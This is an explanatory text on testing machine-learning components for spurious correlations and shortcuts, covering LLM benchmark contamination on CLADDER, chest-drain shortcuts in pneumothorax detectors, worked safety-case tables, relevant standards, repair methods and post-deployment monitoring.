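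If a benchmark is public, a model may have seen its answers in training. One remedy is to have a program generate new questions and calculate the answers. CLADDER, released in 2023, does this for causal reasoning. A question might be whether wearing a bell reduces a hiker's risk of meeting a bear, given that 2% of hikers with bells and 5% of hikers without them met one. The right way to calculate the answer depends on what causes what, since hikers with bells may also choose safer trails.

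In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions and found that many can be answered with a shortcut. For some types, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the answer. For questions about collider bias, a correlation that appears when people select data based on a shared effect, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not".

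They trained a random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, on features such as question length and the presence of certain words. The table compares it with language models on CLADDER and on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions. Guessing would score 50% on either.

| Model | CLADDER | Collider questions only | CounterBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 79.1% |
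| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63.9% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 52.1% |

A score of about 87% on CLADDER therefore requires no causal reasoning. Removing the description of which variables affect which, along with other background, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points across five leading models. Even with essential probabilities removed, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% over 100 runs to about 0%.

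Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLADDER data in training and learned its patterns. Four open models improved quickly when the researchers trained them on CLADDER, and all exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples. But the table also contains evidence against this explanation. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns well should get nearly all the collider questions right, as the random forest does, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.7%. The random forest's patterns also carried over to CounterBench, while the commercial models, all from OpenAI, scored at chance there. The study shows convincingly that CLADDER scores can't establish causal reasoning, but it doesn't settle how the models reach their answers.

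### Testing without the training data

A tester who can't see a foundation model's training data can't rank the data's attributes with G-AUDIT or trace an answer to training images. But the tester can usually get the data the developer used to adapt the model, as well as published research on the foundation model. If CLIP relies on text in images, for example, text belongs on the list of cues to test in every component built on CLIP.

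The tester should run the finished component with its real instructions and software. Asadi and colleagues found that chat applications noticed missing images more often than the same companies' programming interfaces did, until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1".

A mutation test counts changed answers, or flips, but "a young grizzly" and "a brown bear" are different words for the same answer. The tester can sort answers into categories, such as bear, dog, other and refusal, using rules fixed before looking at the results. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. If 4% of answers change when the tester repeats the question with the same photograph, a flip rate of 5% after removing the snow is weak evidence that snow matters.

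Sorting thousands of answers usually requires another language model as judge, and its errors limit what the test can show. If the judge puts 2% of answers in the wrong category, up to about 4% of pairs will look like flips when nothing has changed. That is far too many to support a bound of 0.1%, so people would have to check every apparent flip and a sample of the other pairs. The judge's input also matters. Asadi and colleagues' judge received only the answer, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' judge also received a description of the image given to the model, so it could detect an answer that correctly described the wrong picture.

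The order of the options in a multiple-choice test should not affect a model's answer. If the tester randomly reorders four options, a model that has memorised "the answer is B" will be right only about 25% of the time. But a model that has memorised the wording of the right option will still pass, so the tester also needs contrast sets, which change the right answer.

*Generating fresh items.* A model can't have been trained on photographs that the park's cameras took after its release. New questions from a public generator offer less protection. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the fresh CLADDER questions and between 94.1 and 95.2% on the published ones, so it probably hadn't just memorised individual answers, but it could still have learned the generator's patterns, which would help it on both sets. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator private, or at least comparing every language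 model with a simple model trained on the public examples.

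## How can test results support a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start from a claim about the whole system and break it into smaller claims until a test result or other evidence can support each one. They also write down the reasoning and assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. The National Academies committee cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example.

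In X-ray detection of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), for example, the best-known spurious cue is the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to let trapped air escape from around the lung. The tube is visible on the X-ray, and a detector that relies on it finds patients who are already being treated and misses those who still need treatment.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained detectors for collapsed lungs on up to 24,000 X-rays. The AUC was 0.85 when every test patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.77 when none did. The gap was wider on X-rays from another collection (0.81 against 0.66). None of the test patients without a collapsed lung had a drain, so these tests couldn't show whether drains cause false alarms.

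*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) reports results for a standard network trained on data in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on X-rays where drain and disease agreed, but 0.23 where they disagreed. This means that about 77% of the time, it rated a patient who had only a drain as more likely to have a collapsed lung than a patient with an untreated one. The test set had only 100 images, and the researchers kept only X-rays on which software could confidently tell whether there was a drain, so the drain was probably a clearer cue than in everyday practice.

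### The claim and its limits

Suppose a developer wants to use such a detector at three hospitals to move suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologists' reading list. A radiologist still reads every image, but an untreated patient at the bottom of the list could wait hours. The safety case therefore needs the claim that, for adults at these hospitals, the detector's reliance on chest drains does not cause too many missed cases or false alarms.

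The developer has to define "too many" numerically before seeing any test results. If the hospitals see 240 untreated collapsed lungs a year, a 3-point loss of sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs that the detector finds) means about seven more patients waiting each year. The developer has to justify accepting that number in the hazard analysis. The table gives invented limits and results, with 1,500 X-rays in each of the four groups and 1,000 edits of each kind.

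| Measurement | Limit | Result | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity without a drain | 95% lower bound of at least 90% | 92.0%, bound 90.8% | Yes |
| Sensitivity with a drain minus sensitivity without | 90% interval within 3 points of zero | 1.0 point (−0.6 to 2.6) | Yes |
| False alarm rate with a drain minus rate without | 90% interval within 3 points of zero | 2.0 points (0.7 to 3.3) | No |
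| Flips to "normal" after removing a drain | 95% upper bound below 1% | 4 flips, bound 0.9% | Yes |
| Flips to "collapsed" after adding a drain | 95% upper bound below 2% | 14 flips, bound 2.2% | No |

The limit for added drains is looser because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case, though it still delays whoever was next on the list.

### The list of cues and the labels

To find cues besides the drain, the developer asks the radiographers how they take the pictures, ranks the recorded attributes, clusters the errors of an early version and reads about earlier failures. The resulting list contains drains, text markers, portable scanners and the patient's age. The safety case should describe this search as well as its results, so that a reviewer can judge what the search might have missed.

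Somebody also has to record which X-rays show a drain. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a network for this task that had 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on its held-out test, and warns that its labels may contain errors. Because the network missed no drains in that test, all its errors were false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients without a collapsed lung have a drain. The network would flag all 100, but would also wrongly flag at least 287 of the others (2.9% of 9,900). Only about a quarter of the X-rays in the group "drain, no collapsed lung" would then show a drain, so a detector that relied heavily on drains could look almost harmless.

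People should therefore check every image in the rare groups. They may not need to be radiologists. In the study by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains separately, then discussed or discarded any images they disagreed on.

The diagnoses do need an expert. In both of that study's collections, software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. If such software mistakes a mention of a drain for a diagnosis of collapsed lung, some images with drains will be wrongly labelled as collapsed lung, and a model that uses the drain as a shortcut will score better than it should on a test that uses those labels.

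### What the group tests and edits can support

In the invented results, the group tests and the edits both show more false alarms when a drain is present. Sicker patients could explain the first result and editing artifacts could explain the second, but since the two agree, the detector very probably relies on drains to some extent.

Combining tests also strengthens the evidence about missed cases. Erasing a tube may leave a dressing or air under the skin, which are also signs of treatment, so the 0.9% bound covers only reliance on the tube. Untreated patients have none of these signs, and the detector still finds 92% of their collapsed lungs. Some patients also have X-rays from just before and just after staff removed a drain. These make matched pairs without editing, although the lung may have changed in between.

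### Do explanations count as evidence?

In the invented case, a radiologist and an engineer also look through attribution maps, several of which highlight the wires of a heart monitor. The developer adds wires to the list of cues and runs the same group tests and edits for wires. Those results can support a bound on the detector's reliance on wires, which the maps alone could not.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, got suggestions of this kind from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters attribution maps. In images of tissue, they were looking for colour differences between hospitals, but one analysis grouped the images by a black bar that appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue. In photographs of celebrities, they were looking for gender as the cue, but the clusters often followed the background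 colour instead. They did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background. Because the analysis missed cues they knew were there, a review that finds nothing is weak evidence that a component has no shortcuts.

Explanations arguably deserve more weight. The National Academies committee presents an explanation capability, alongside mutation tests, as a way to check for shortcuts. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, includes a review of explanations among the steps of an independent assessment. Tests only sample a component's behaviour, but understanding how it works could also provide evidence about inputs and cues that nobody has tested. Similarly, engineers can open a bridge without testing every possible mix of vehicles because they understand how the structure carries a load.

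This argument works when the explanation is complete and exact. The weights of Verma's simple news detector, for example, are its decision rule. An engineer can also limit what a component can use. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that first locates the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to show a collapse, and reports comparable performance with and without chest tubes. If a detector receives only the pixels inside the lungs, an engineer can show from the code that it can't read a text marker in the corner, though it could still use a drain that crosses the lung.

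Attribution maps of deep networks are incomplete and inexact, and they were often misleading in trials with planted shortcuts. They shouldn't support an acceptance limit until trials have measured their error rates for the kind of cue being tested for.

### The doubts that remain

Even if the detector had met all five limits, the safety case would have to list the doubts that remain. The search may have missed a cue. The hospitals may buy drains that look different from those in the test. The detector may also fail on a combination too rare in the data to affect the averages much, such as a drain and a pacemaker in the same patient. For each doubt, the developer should collect more evidence, exclude the condition from the operational domain or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

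### What standards and regulators require

The closest match to this kind of argument is AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning that the University of York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, from scoping to deployment, and provides an argument pattern for each. Sahu and Carlan follow AMLAS by treating the adequacy of the test data as a separate part of the safety argument. York's shorter guidance page, *Verification of the learned model*, calls for evidence from all defined operating scenarios and for test data that are separate from the training data. The page doesn't mention spurious correlations, and a held-out test set could meet both conditions while containing the same spurious correlations as the training data.

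The international documents differ in scope and force:

- *ISO 21448* (2022) covers road vehicles and, as Sahu and Carlan noted, leaves open how to collect realistic data.
- *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue before a full standard is ready.
- *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) covers functional safety and AI systems in general. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements.
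- *UL 4600*, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires developers of autonomous products to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. It doesn't primarily concern software that advises a doctor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the most relevant regulator for the X-ray detector. Its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients. But a developer who reported results only by age and sex would not separate patients with drains from those without. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, treats explainability as part of assurance, which is closer to the view that explanations are evidence in their own right.

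The National Academies committee concluded that guidance has progressed but that safety-critical systems still need new standards, regulations and testing methods. Developers therefore have to justify limits such as the 3-point margin themselves. For medical devices, they usually do this within the ISO 14971 risk management process. The committee also noted that medical imaging software commonly advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient, whereas developers in many other safety-critical fields are expected to show before deployment that a system is safe without relying on human intervention.

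### After a failed test

The detector failed two of its five limits. Widening the margin from 3 points to 4 after seeing these results would make the limit meaningless. The developer could legitimately either repair the detector or exclude patients with drains from the operational domain. If those patients were excluded, software would have to recognise drains reliably, and the safety case would have to account for its errors.

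Kina and Petersen propose a simple repair. A network trained on skewed data learns that the disease is more common among patients with drains and raises their scores accordingly. If $\pi_g$ is the share of patients in a group who have the disease and $\pi^*$ is a common reference value, the adjusted score $r'$ for an original score $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\pi^*\,(1-\pi_g)}{(1-\pi^*)\,\pi_g}.$$

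Suppose that 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without have a collapsed lung. With $\pi^* = 0.5$, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and a score of 0.25 for a patient without one both become 0.5, because the drain accounted for the whole difference. In the experiments, a recalibration based on this idea raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on X-rays showing either a drain or a collapsed lung, but not both, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on the rest. The network had therefore also learned something about lungs. But an AUC of 0.73 is poor for a safety-critical use, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

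Delzer and Bender compared five other repairs in April 2026, under the conditions that a developer with little data would face. In most of their data sets, only 2% of the images in one or both classes broke the pattern, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. The methods were:

- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers from each group.
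- *Group DRO* minimises the loss on the worst group.
- *P-ClArC* finds the direction inside the network that represents the cue, much as TCAV does, and removes it.
- *RR-ClArC* retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) is the method of Bender and colleagues, which adds edited images with their original labels to the training data.

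The table lists worst-group accuracy for six of the nine versions of the data. In the skewed versions marked "both", the cue predicts each class. In the version marked "one", the cue is skewed in only one class.

| Task and cue | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square, background (both) | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
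| Smile, watermark (both) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, gender (both) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer, hospital (both) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Cancer, hospital (one) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicle stage, size (natural) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine versions, but it lowered accuracy on the worst group in one of the cancer tasks. No method reached 90% on the worst group in any version, so none of the repaired networks would have met a limit like the one for untreated patients. The ranking of the methods is less certain because Bender helped to develop CFKD, and a network trained on balanced data again acted as CFKD's judge in place of a person. DFR also had to reuse images that the network had already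 learned from, although it normally retrains on held-out data.

Choosing between repaired versions was also unreliable. When a group has two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a bad model can get both images right by luck. All the methods except CFKD also needed group labels. When Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, they got no usable ones for four of the nine versions.

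### Why a repair requires new tests for every cue

Each of these data sets had one designated cue, and Delzer and Bender leave open what happens when several interact. A simple calculation shows how removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose that half the training X-rays show a collapsed lung. Drains appear in 90% of those and 10% of the others, while marks from a portable scanner appear in 80% and 20%. If the two cues are otherwise unrelated, the best detector that ignores the lung itself uses the score

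$$\pm \ln 9 \pm \ln 4,$$

with a plus sign for each cue that is present and a minus sign for each that is absent. A positive score means "collapsed". Since $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$, the drain decides every answer. Erasing the scanner's marks never changes the answer, so the flip rate for that cue is zero.

If a repair removes only the drain's influence, the score becomes $\pm \ln 4$. The scanner's marks then decide every answer, so their flip rate is 100%. The earlier result was correct for the old detector but does not apply to the repaired one. Measuring scores as well as answers would have given a warning, because erasing the marks from an X-ray with a drain lowered the old detector's probability of a collapsed lung from 97% to 69%.

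After any repair, the developer has to repeat the tests for every cue on the list, search for new cues and use fresh test data, because the old data guided the repair. Any X-rays collected for the repair may also have introduced a new accidental pattern. According to the National Academies committee, most regulations already require testing and recertification when a safety-critical system changes. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer describe planned changes and their tests in its original application. Such a plan could include the full set of tests for spurious correlations.

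### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can catch changes that happen after testing, such as a new type of drain. The hospitals can compare the detector's answers with the radiologists' final diagnoses, separately for patients with and without drains. But a drop in sensitivity can take months to detect. With 20 untreated collapsed lungs a month, a detector with 92% sensitivity misses about 10 in six months, and one whose sensitivity has fallen to 85% misses about 18. If the developer investigates whenever there are 16 or more misses in six months, an unchanged detector will cause an unnecessary investigation about 3% of the time, and the worse one will go undetected about a quarter of the time.

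A runtime monitor can react sooner, because it checks each input before anyone knows the diagnosis. Sahu and Carlan recommend using one to block inputs unlike those covered by the tests, and using failures that still get through to measure the remaining risk. For the X-ray detector, a monitor might send images with an unfamiliar kind of tube to a radiologist. The National Academies committee warns that such monitors can miss a new kind of object if it differs from the familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data.

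The committee calls for an "outer loop" in which developers detect new conditions, collect data about them and retrain the system. Each retrained version needs the full set of tests before it replaces the old one.
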